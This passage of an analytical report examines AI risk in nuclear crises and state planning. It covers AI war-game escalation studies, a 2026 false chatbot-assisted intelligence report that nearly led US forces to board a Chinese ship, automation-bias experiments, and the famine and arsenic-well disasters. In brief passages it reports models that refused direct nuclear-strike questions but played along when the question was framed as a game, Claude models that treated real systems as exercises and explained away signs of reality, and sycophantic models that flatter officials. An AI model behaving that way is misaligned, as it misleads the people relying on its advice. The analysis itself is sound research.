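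League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of how the games are designed. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received more tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson do not claim that their results are conclusive, because they ran each version just a few times and their set-up differed from Payne's in more than one way.

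Payne's rules do reward escalation, because the side that chooses the more severe action gains territory and a large enough lead wins the game. A model that escalates may simply be playing well. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes another set of simulations, in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most conflicts ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

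Both explanations are a problem for using a model as an adviser. If training texts cause the escalation, it may appear in any crisis. If the stated goal causes it, a careless instruction could be enough to trigger it, and governments in a crisis usually want to settle the dispute on their own terms.

### What the games cannot show

A war game can reveal a failure, such as a model that abandons its restraint when a deadline approaches. It can't show how often that failure would occur in real advice, because nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of future nuclear crises. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that games should serve as stress tests for AI systems, and that a good result doesn't prove a system is safe.

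Models may also behave differently because they are in a game. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Their real advice could therefore be more cautious than their moves in games. But a model that has been exposed to nuclear crises only through books and simulations might treat a real one as an exercise, as Claude models did with real computer systems in the 2026 incidents that Anthropic disclosed.

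The experiments also gave models a different role from the one they are likely to have in a real crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to summarise intelligence or list options than to choose a strike. None of these experiments measured how well models judge whether a warning is real, as Petrov had to. The accidents in Payne's experiment come closest, but his results don't show how often the models correctly recognised them. Jensen and colleagues deliberately used questions without correct answers.

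A useful test would give models realistic sensor data from simulated attacks and unfamiliar faults, and count both false alarms and missed attacks. It should include human officers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers, so their study can't show whether people would have been more consistent.

### People also fail in crises

Petrov's example makes human judgment look more reliable than it is. In the same month, Soviet officers mistook an airliner for a hostile aircraft and shot it down. In 1979, NORAD's staff concluded that an attack was under way even though none of their sensors had detected a launch. If Petrov really thought the odds were 50-50, another officer with the same information might well have confirmed the warning.

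People have sometimes made mistakes in a crisis even though the computer's data was correct. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members reported that the plane was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

Supporters of military AI argue that software could help leaders make decisions when they have only minutes. As a speaker on a Lawfare podcast summarised their case, AI can pick out a signal from noise faster than people and suggest possible responses. The speaker objected that people had repeatedly stepped in when automated systems failed. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't rule out a system that helps them find such failures.

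AI could plausibly have helped with all of these false alarms. A program could calculate when the sun, a satellite and a cloud layer might line up, and lower its confidence in launch warnings during those minutes. It could flag that a count of 2 missiles followed by 200 did not fit any known attack, or that no sensor had supplied the data on NORAD's screens. These checks are easy to describe now that investigators have found the faults, but the next false alarm will probably have a different cause.

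An AI adviser could also make human judgment worse. Petrov doubted Oko partly because it was new and he knew its weaknesses. If a system has given correct warnings and explanations for ten years, its operators will have less reason to doubt it and less practice judging for themselves. Automation bias of this kind may have contributed to the false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in 2026.

### Can AI recognise an unfamiliar situation?

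Language models are better equipped than older software to recognize an odd situation, because they can compare it with a wide range of written knowledge and express uncertainty. Evidence that they do so reliably is mixed.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no good answer, for example because they rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models better at solving problems, but it also made them decline unanswerable questions 24% less often on average.

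The 2026 Princeton study of agent reliability found that newer models' confidence is better calibrated, but on general-assistant tasks it is no better at showing which answers are wrong. A commander facing a missile warning would need to know whether that particular warning was wrong.

A model may also fail to use an ability it has. Claude Mythos 5 overlooked signs of a real system, though fresh copies of it could identify those signs. This favours having a separate system, preferably with its own sensor data, whose only task is to look for reasons a warning might be false.

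Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question could be another warning sign. If it recommends a nuclear threat in three runs and restraint in two, its advice should carry little weight. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake in every run.

The best protection against a false alarm may be submarines and mobile missiles that can survive a first strike, rather than better detection. A country that has them can wait for explosions before it retaliates, as Soviet forces apparently planned to do in 1983, so a false alarm need not lead to a launch. By contrast, the United States added an option in the late 1970s to launch its missiles while an attack was under way, and Blair argued that this weakened the older safeguard of first confirming that the attack was real. A country that leaves less time for that confirmation depends more on its warning system,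 whether human or AI, being right the first time.

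## The false AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The officials who nearly acted on the report apparently learned only at the last moment that AI had played a part in it. Petrov, by contrast, knew in 1983 that his warning came from a new computer system, and he doubted it partly for that reason.

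### What CNN's sources said

CNN published Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) on September 18. The story relied on anonymous sources, and the more dramatic details come from fewer people than the headlines suggest. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces passages in which four sources describe plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air.

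Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the chatbot's error. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN itself said, more cautiously, that a US operation against a Chinese vessel could have spiralled into armed conflict.

ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest summary of what the analyst did. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

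CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Keating points out that we also don't know exactly how officials found the error. Some retellings fill these gaps. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered the problem, but CNN credits officials who examined the analyst's work. In *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, the blogger Brittiney V (2026) says that words such as "Iran" and "nuclear" pushed the model towards the most dramatic story, but this is a guess, since nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer.

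The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the information about the ship originated, did not respond to CNN. The news agency AFP also asked US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, and got no immediate reply. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), AFP's story in The Straits Times, attributes the whole account to CNN, as does Keating's article two weeks later. The account therefore still depends on one news organisation's reporting. Several people describing the same preparations is fairly good evidence that the preparations happened, but weaker evidence about the cause, because the sources may all have heard the same internal explanation.

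### The analyst's part and the machine's

If CNN's account is right, the chatbot misidentified the cargo and the analyst passed the answer on without checking it well enough. Nothing suggests that either meant any harm, so this counts as a mistake rather than misuse or misalignment.

It is harder to know how much difference the AI made. Many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, and a person working alone might have misread the same manifest. In 1993, the United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in a Saudi port found none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while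 knowing less about where it came from.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, observes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers who might doubt an answer in a chat window have little reason to recheck a finished report, because it suggests that trained people have already weighed the evidence. CNN's account does not make clear whether a supervisor reviewed the report before it went out.

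The conditions the analyst worked under also made the error more likely. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. It aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models at every classification level. According to Schuler's summary of CNN's reporting, the effort is decentralised, and different organisations follow different safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying AI output. The Chinese scholar Shen Yi made a similar criticism in the state-run Global Times, saying that speed becomes dangerous when it takes precedence over verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

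### From a boarding to a nuclear war

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, argues that the technology industry worries about imaginary disasters and overlooks a real one. He writes that the incident could have led to the extinction of humanity. For the false report to cause even a catastrophe of a million deaths through nuclear war, several more things would have had to go wrong:

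1. The boarding goes ahead, and people die. The crew might have surrendered without a fight. Nobody outside the military knows who owned the ship, whether it carried guards or whether Chinese warships were nearby.
2. China responds with force. It could instead have protested, demanded compensation or detained Americans.
3. The clash grows into open war. Both governments would have had strong reasons to stop, but each might also have feared looking weak.
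4. One side uses nuclear weapons, and the exchange is large enough to kill a million people. China has promised since 1964 never to use them first. The United States has made no such promise, and some analysts doubt that China's would hold if American strikes threatened its nuclear forces.

A long conventional war between the two countries might also kill a million people, so a catastrophe would not require the last step.

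Earlier incidents suggest that the first two steps are far from automatic. In late 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Brittiney V summarises, US special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean, seized Chinese-made components that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile programme, and let the ship sail on. China has also refrained from military retaliation after incidents in which its citizens died. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had misidentified the building, killing three Chinese journalists. In 2001, a Chinese pilot died when his fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and China held the American crew for 11 days.

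These cases are reassuring, but there are only four, including the Yinhe. Even if they were a random sample, four incidents without military retaliation would be compatible with a retaliation rate as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. China's armed forces are also much stronger than they were in 2001, and in 2026 the United States was fighting a war in the same region.

An invented calculation shows how much depends on these uncertain steps. Suppose the first three each have a 10% chance once the one before has happened, and the last has a 5% chance. The chance that a boarding ends in a nuclear catastrophe is then

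0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. If every step is three times as likely, the result is 81 times higher, about one in 250. Neither set of figures is obviously unreasonable, so we can't say how close the incident came to nuclear war within a factor of 81. Biddle's reading is possible, but it skips every step at which people could still have stopped.

The risk also depends on how often such errors occur. Suppose US personnel produce 300,000 AI-assisted intelligence reports a year, one in 100,000 contains an error that could start an operation against a nuclear-armed country, and officials catch nine in ten of these errors. The remaining errors would lead to 0.3 mistaken operations a year. A nuclear catastrophe would then occur about once in 67,000 years with the lower escalation figure, and about once in 800 years with the higher one. Wider use of AI would shorten both intervals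 if reliability and checking stayed the same.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Herbert Lin, a security researcher, state their conclusion in the title of an October 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI doesn't need "superintelligence" or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. Their 2020 chapter *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* explains why leaders might fail to stop an escalation. People feel less for each additional victim, so a million deaths hardly seem worse than 100,000. When values conflict, leaders also tend to choose the option easiest to justify, and in a crisis, protecting national security is easier to justify than sparing foreign civilians.

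The ship incident supports the claim in the title only for the start of the chain, since an ordinary error by an unremarkable chatbot set a military operation in motion. The psychological argument makes the later steps more plausible but doesn't establish how likely they are. The same psychological weaknesses were present during the Cold War and in every US-China crisis since, and leaders de-escalated each time.

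### Evidence that checking worked

A more optimistic reading is that the military's safeguards worked. Officials examined the evidence more closely as the action became more serious, and they stopped before anyone boarded the ship. It is also sensible to check just before an irreversible step, because officials then have the most information about what they are about to do.

How reassuring this is depends on why they looked. If the rules require someone to trace the evidence before any operation against a nuclear-armed country, d in the formula may be high for the decisions where it matters most. But if they looked only because one officer happened to become suspicious, the next false report may get through. It isn't clear from CNN's account which of these happened. In either case, the report had already got past everyone who read it between the analyst and the final review, and with aircraft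 in the air, there was little time for another check if the final review had failed.

Human checks failed elsewhere in the same war. In late February 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children, according to Keating. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found two main failures: officials had missed an intelligence analyst's note, and military computer systems had not exchanged data.

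AI's role in that strike is disputed. Keating writes that the cause was probably outdated data in the Maven Smart System, command software made by Palantir. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who say people were at fault. Military planners would have chosen a fixed site like this in advance, whereas the AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The strike may therefore not be an AI mistake, but it is still evidence against relying on human review at high speed. Maven helped the military strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If 1% of those targets were wrong and reviewers caught nine in ten of the errors, one mistaken strike would still go ahead.

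### Automation bias in experiments

Keating calls the ship incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, although we don't know what the analyst checked. But automation bias doesn't explain why officials prepared the operation. They seem to have believed they were reading an ordinary report, so they were misled because they trusted their colleagues.

Automation bias takes two forms. People may miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003, or they may follow the machine's wrong advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the first form by having students monitor a simulated flight display, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students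 without an aid.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested the second form on 27 radiologists, who rated breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. If a reviewer's chance of overruling a wrong answer is between 20% and 46%, d for that reviewer is below a half.

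*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a more recent experiment that found the same weakness in people advised by a language model. The researchers asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and the others received advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases. All of them were free to ignore the advice and use other sources. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the second group's scores on those were about 23 percentage points lower.

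How a model presents its answer also affects how far people trust it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate language models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. This fits Schuler's point about the ship report's format, since a complete, well-organised document gives the same kind of false reassurance.

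Knowing a lot about AI seems to help people avoid relying on it too much, but knowing a little may be worse than knowing nothing. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A military that gives AI to millions of people at once will have many users who know only a little about it.

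None of these experiments tested intelligence officers in a war, and errors were much more common in the experiments than they should be in a good system. People usually get worse at spotting errors when errors are rare. But an officer about to board a Chinese ship has far more reason to be careful than a student at a simulated display, and can ask colleagues for help.

### What a human in the loop can catch

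A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve a machine's recommendation before it takes effect. Requiring one would have changed nothing in the ship incident, because humans were already making all the decisions based on false information. One person asked the question, a person circulated the report, and others planned the operation. The AI system never controlled a weapon or gave an order.

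Human approval can also become a formality. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas members. According to the magazine, soldiers in the early months of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, although it was wrong in up to 10% of cases. Some of the magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military disputed this account and said analysts examined each target independently. Brittiney V quotes a CNN source who said the US military had "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

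The case for human approval is still strong where the reviewer has information or expertise that the AI lacks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. For a cargo report, this suggests giving the reviewer the original manifest and access to someone who knows nuclear equipment, because a reviewer who sees only the finished report can judge little more than whether it is well written.

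Labelling AI-assisted reports would have helped the officials in this case, who became suspicious only late. But a label would lose much of its value once nearly every report carried it. Linking each claim to its evidence would be more useful, because readers could see which parts came from a document and which parts a model inferred. Software can do some of this work. According to Keating, Palantir changed Maven after the school strike so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. That may catch outdated records, but a second check by a similar model is likely to repeat some of the first one's errors.

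The military could also measure how well its reviewers perform. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and record how often the staff notice them. Intelligence agencies could do the same with false reports, in exercises that can't lead to a real operation. That would give an estimate of d, which a single success reported in the news can't provide. The exercises would take staff time. Officers who expect planted errors might also be more alert than usual, so the estimate could be too high.

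### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement between the two countries, though it has no means of verification. It rules out the most direct way an AI mistake could start a nuclear war, which is for a machine to order a launch. The ship incident did not violate the statement, because it involved no nuclear decision and no machine had the authority to make decisions.

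After President Donald Trump and Xi held a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

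Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons, including the decision to board a ship. But requiring only that people be "involved" is weak, since the analyst and the officials in spring 2026 would have met that requirement. A rule that addressed this kind of mistake would have to say what those people must do. For example, it could require someone other than the author to check the report against its original sources before any use of force. Another country would find it hard to verify compliance, because the rule concerns how an intelligence service works internally. Each government could still adopt the rule on its own, because neither gains anything from attacking the wrong ship.

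## Famine and poisoned wells from well-meant plans

US officials found the error in the ship report before anyone boarded the ship, but government planners often learn of their errors much later. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed more than 16 million people by most estimates, and arsenic in Bangladesh's drinking-water wells will probably kill more than a million. Both disasters came from plans meant to improve people's lives, so they are a hard test of DeepMind's premise that severe harm from human mistakes is extremely unlikely.

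### How China's harvest plan failed

In 1958, Mao Zedong's government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn China into an industrial country within a few years. By then the state controlled all food production. Peasants worked on collective farms and ate in communal kitchens. They could not store their own grain, trade it or move away, so they had nothing to fall back on if the state's plans failed.

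Several mistakes cut China's harvest. The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko had denied that plants of the same species compete with each other, and officials who followed his theories made farmers plant far too densely. They also had people kill sparrows, which eat grain but also the insects that damage it. Local leaders moved millions of workers from the fields to steelmaking, often in small furnaces that produced useless metal. Bad weather did further damage. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts the harvest of 19 provinces at 142 million tons in 1958, 123 million in 1959 and 106 million in 1960.

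Meanwhile, many local officials exaggerated their harvests because they were under pressure to meet targets or hoped for promotion. The government raised its share of the grain from 15% in 1957 to 24% in 1959. It used this grain to feed the cities, build up reserves and pay for foreign machinery. Early in 1960, villages across the country ran out of food.

The demographer Ansley Coale estimated that 16.5 million people died, Judith Banister estimated 30 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter 45 million. The records are poor, and each estimate depends on an assumption about how many people would have died in those years anyway.

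### Enough grain, in the wrong places

Meng and colleagues calculated that the countryside as a whole still had enough food after the government had taken its share. In 1959 rural people kept about 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they thought necessary to prevent mass deaths. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. They also found that during the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, which was not true in other years.

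Officials falsified harvest figures at the time, so the researchers estimated each province's harvest from its weather, land and rural population. They checked the pattern at county level with the 1990 census, where unusually few people born during the famine years in a county is a sign that the famine was severe.

They explain this by the way the government collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on harvests usually at least two years old, because verifying a harvest often took more than a year. It took a larger share from productive regions and did not lower the quota much when a harvest failed.

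Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of food. Region A normally grows 250 tons and region B 170, but one year in five both harvests are 20% smaller. The government bases its quotas on the average harvest. In a bad year, the result (rounded to whole tons) is as follows:

| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
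| Taken or received | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The total harvest of 336 tons is more than the 300 tons needed to feed everyone, but region A, which has the best land, goes hungry. If the government had adjusted the quotas after the harvest, each place could have had 112 tons.

In the real data, more people died where the harvest fell further below the forecast. The researchers estimate that inflexible quotas account for 32% to 43% of the famine's deaths. They describe the calculation as rough, and it can't separate the effect of taking too much grain from that of sending relief too late. Those percentages imply 5 million to 19 million deaths, depending on which estimate of the famine's total deaths is used. The lowest figure is five times this report's threshold for a catastrophe.

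### Was the famine an honest error?

China's leaders had silenced many of the people who could have corrected them, so those deaths were not all due to an honest error. A political purge in 1957 removed able officials, including statisticians who would have forecast the 1959 harvest. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine. Mao dismissed him, and the government collected the grain as planned. A small committee made nearly all decisions about grain, and Mao had cut its meetings from two a week to six a year.

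Officials then turned a shortage into mass starvation by forcibly searching homes for hidden grain and stopping hungry people from leaving. Even with the same bad forecasts, far fewer people would have died if peasants had been free to keep their crops or walk to a province that had food.

The leaders also knew of the danger. In 1957, Mao had warned party members against taking too much grain, which he called Stalin's mistake. His government's later refusal to believe bad news resembles the recklessness that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos 5, which explained away the signs that its target was real. By the spring of 1960, the government's conduct is hard to call a mistake, yet it began a systematic response only that summer and large grain deliveries only in 1961. Those deliveries used up 30 million tons of reserves, enough to feed about 370 million people for a year at the survival ration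 in the study.

There is still a good case that honest error played a large part. Meng and colleagues think party leaders may have sincerely expected harvests to keep growing. The fixed quotas also had the sensible purpose of giving local officials less reason to lie. Officials exaggerated harvests to impress their superiors or understated them to keep grain for their villages, and the quotas ignored their reports.

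The researchers also found that the provinces that pursued the Great Leap Forward most zealously were not the most productive, so zeal can't explain why productive provinces suffered most. But comparing provinces can't measure the effect of rules that applied to all of them, such as the ban on leaving. Most plausibly, mistakes caused the shortage, while coercion and silence made it so deadly. The famine is therefore only a partial precedent for harm that nobody intends or knowingly accepts.

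### The wells nobody tested for arsenic

Bangladeshis chose to use tube wells. In the 1970s, many villagers drank from ponds and other surface water full of germs, and diarrhoea killed up to 36 of every 1,000 babies. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, worked with the government to install tube wells, which are narrow pipes sunk into the ground with a hand pump on top. Groundwater contains few germs, and the wells were cheap and convenient. *Toxic torts*, by Atkins, Hassan and Dunn, reports that a well also became a status symbol and that families spent their own money on them. The country eventually had around 12 million tube wells.

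Much of the shallow groundwater also contains natural arsenic, a poison without colour, taste or smell. Smith, Lingas and Rahman explain in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* that standard water tests did not include arsenic when the wells were installed. In 1983 a dermatologist in Calcutta identified the first patients with skin damage from arsenic, all from the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal. By 1987 he and his colleagues had seen several patients from Bangladesh. But nobody confirmed arsenic in a Bangladeshi well until 1993, about 20 years after the programme began. In 1997, UNICEF still counted the tube wells when it reported that it had beaten its target of giving 80% of the population "safe" water.

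The British Geological Survey missed a chance to find the arsenic earlier. Its 1992 report covered 31 elements in Bangladeshi groundwater, but not arsenic, according to Casemine's *Sutradhar v. Natural Environment Research Council*. A villager with arsenic poisoning later sued the Survey's parent body, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected his claim in 2006. According to the legal database InforMEA, the court reasoned that nobody had asked the Survey to check whether the water was safe to drink, and that the report listed exactly what had been tested. Only a reader who already suspected arsenic could have noticed that it was missing.

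Estimates of how many people the arsenic affected depend on who is counted. The often-quoted figure of 35 to 77 million is the whole population of the regions with contaminated wells, and not all of these people drank from one. *Arsenic in tube well water in Bangladesh* (Flanagan, Johnston and Zheng, 2012) used a 2009 national survey of household water and estimated that about 45 million people drank water above the World Health Organization's guideline of 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre. About 20 million of them drank water above Bangladesh's own limit of 50 micrograms.

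Flanagan and colleagues attribute nearly 43,000 adult deaths a year, or one in 18, to arsenic. At that rate, arsenic kills a million people in about 23 years. They also estimate that it will eventually kill between 1 and 5 million of the 90 million children born between 2000 and 2030, depending on how quickly their exposure ends. These figures are uncertain. Up to 19,000 of the yearly deaths occur among people whose water is now within the national limit, some of whom may have drunk much worse water in the past. Columbia Public Health's *One in Five Deaths in Bangladesh Linked to Arsenic* gives a far higher share, but the research behind it followed people in a single subdistrict.

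The wells may also have saved many lives. Infant mortality fell from 151 per 1,000 in 1960 to 83 in 1996, and Atkins and colleagues credit at least part of this to clean water. *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* is more doubtful and points to better treatment, especially rehydration salts for children with diarrhoea. Either way, the mistake was the lack of early arsenic testing, not the drilling itself. Groundwater from below about 150 metres usually contains little arsenic, so an early test would have let the agencies keep much of the benefit and avoid much of the harm.

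This is a mistake in the sense used here rather than a structural risk, because any one of several organisations could have prevented it by running the test. It also shows that N in the formula, the number of potentially catastrophic decisions, is hard to estimate. Nobody in 1975 would have counted choosing which substances to test water for as a decision that could kill a million people. DeepMind's advice to keep AI out of extreme-stakes situations helps only if people can recognise those situations beforehand.

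### Undoing the harm

The remedy for arsenic in a well is, in principle, simply to drink other water. From about 2000, the government and foreign donors tested around 5 million wells. They painted 1.4 million red for unsafe and 3.5 million green for safe, according to *Impact on arsenic exposure of a growing proportion of untested wells*. Many families who had a green well nearby switched to it.

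Progress then stalled. Human Rights Watch's *Nepotism and Neglect* reports that about 20 million people still drank water with arsenic above the national limit in 2013, roughly as many as the earlier testing had found. Families kept drilling cheap shallow wells without testing them, and the public campaigns ended. Politicians steered new government wells towards their supporters. In a check of 125,000 government wells, about 5% exceeded the limit. Human Rights Watch therefore blames the continuing exposure on neglect rather than the original oversight, and some of the projected deaths are due to that neglect.

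Closing a well can also bring back the danger it was meant to remove. According to a study described in *Risky Trade-offs* (Mead, 2004), moving people away from tube wells could at first cause a considerable rise in diarrhoea.

NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025) reports encouraging results from a study that followed nearly 12,000 adults in the subdistrict of Araihazar for two decades. People whose arsenic levels fell from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as those whose levels stayed high, and their risk was close to that of people whose levels had always been low. The researchers adjusted for education, smoking and several other factors, but families who found better water may have had other advantages that explain some of the difference. If the result is right, r was well above zero for many people even after years of drinking the water,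 and each year of delay lowered it.

### Why large plans fail

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott offers a general explanation of such disasters. Officials can't manage what they can't observe, so they turn complicated local arrangements into ones they can count and control from the capital, such as standard fields, surnames or quotas. Scott calls this making society "legible". Taxes and vaccination require legibility, as do bad plans, and it does little harm on its own.

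In Scott's view, the worst disasters need four conditions together, all of which China had in 1959. They are this simplified picture of society, great confidence that scientific planning can redesign society, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist.

Bangladesh had at most the first two. The agencies measured success by counting wells, and they trusted the technology. But families were free to refuse the water. On Scott's account, that freedom should have been enough to prevent a full-scale disaster.

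Scott's account seems to fail in Bangladesh because it assumes that people can tell when a plan is hurting them. He puts great value on practical local knowledge, and in China that knowledge was accurate. Peasants knew that the food was gone, and officials only had to listen to them. But Bangladeshi farmers could not have learned from experience that their water contained a tasteless poison that causes cancer 20 years later. Free speech and the right to refuse are strong protections against errors that people can notice, but someone has to go looking for the errors that they can't.

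Scott's opening example has the same feature. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, usually spruce. The first generation of trees grew very well, and the extent of the damage to the soil became clear only with the next one, about a century after the planting began.

### How delay makes a mistake larger

A slow harm reaches more people because the plan keeps spreading while it seems to work. If a plan spreads at a steady pace,

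People exposed at discovery = people added each year × years until discovery

Suppose a new practice gains a million users a year and eventually kills 5% of them. If the harm appears after a month, about 83,000 people have adopted the practice by then, and about 4,000 of them die. If it takes 20 years to appear, 20 million have adopted it, and a million die at the same 5% death rate.

The wells followed the second pattern. Skin damage from arsenic typically takes about ten years to appear and skin cancer more than 20. In northern Chile, deaths from arsenic were still rising 40 years after the highest exposure began. Success in the early years also encouraged more drilling. In the famine, the first deaths came within months of the grain collection, but the few people in charge took much longer to change their decisions in response.

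### How rare are such mistakes?

Meng and colleagues estimate that famines killed about 70 million people in the twentieth century, more than 60% of them in centrally planned economies. These economies' famines included the Soviet famine of 1932–33, which killed up to 6.5 million people, and the North Korean famine of the 1990s, which killed perhaps 2 to 3 million. If we count these two, the Chinese famine and the poisoned wells as mistakes, there were four such catastrophes in a century, but only the wells remain if we exclude the famines because they involved coercion.

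If an event has happened once in a century, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from once in 18 years to once in 4,000 years. That range is too wide to tell how likely the next one is. The calculation also treats the wells as a random observation, but this section includes them because they went so badly wrong.

A defender of DeepMind's premise could fairly reply that neither plan had proper safety engineering. A trial of dense planting on a few farms, or laboratory tests of a few hundred wells, would have exposed the error cheaply, which supports the view that such mistakes are preventable. But the premise was about how often severe harm happens, and people did not take these precautions because they saw the plans as a farming campaign and a water project rather than as hazardous technology.

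### What an AI planner would share with these planners

Governments have begun to use AI in planning. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help draft laws and suggest changes to existing ones. The same year, the US Department of Veterans Affairs used an AI tool to pick out contracts to consider cancelling. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool read only the opening part of each contract and sometimes got its value badly wrong, turning $35,000 into $34 million. The tool's developer said that other people checked its selections. These uses have much lower stakes than running a country's food supply, but the contract tool judged complicated arrangements from a crude summary, much as Scott's officials did.

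Applying one plan everywhere is also a danger with AI, because fifty governments that ask the same model how to manage fertiliser or drinking water may get much the same answer. Even before AI, standard water tests in many places had the same gap.

Slow feedback is also a problem for plans made by AI, and AI could make it worse. An AI system can write a plan in minutes, but any cancers the plan causes would take just as long to appear. Tube wells took about two decades to reach most of rural Bangladesh, whereas a popular chatbot could spread the same advice worldwide within days.

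An AI planner may flatter the officials it advises, as sycophantic models have done with ordinary users, and it may also receive flattering data. In 1959, a planner that adjusted quotas quickly would have prevented much of the over-collection if it had known the real harvests. With the inflated reports that local officials were sending, it might have raised the quotas further. Fixed quotas were partly a defence against such lies, so a more responsive AI planner would need measurements that the officials could not alter.

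### What AI could do better

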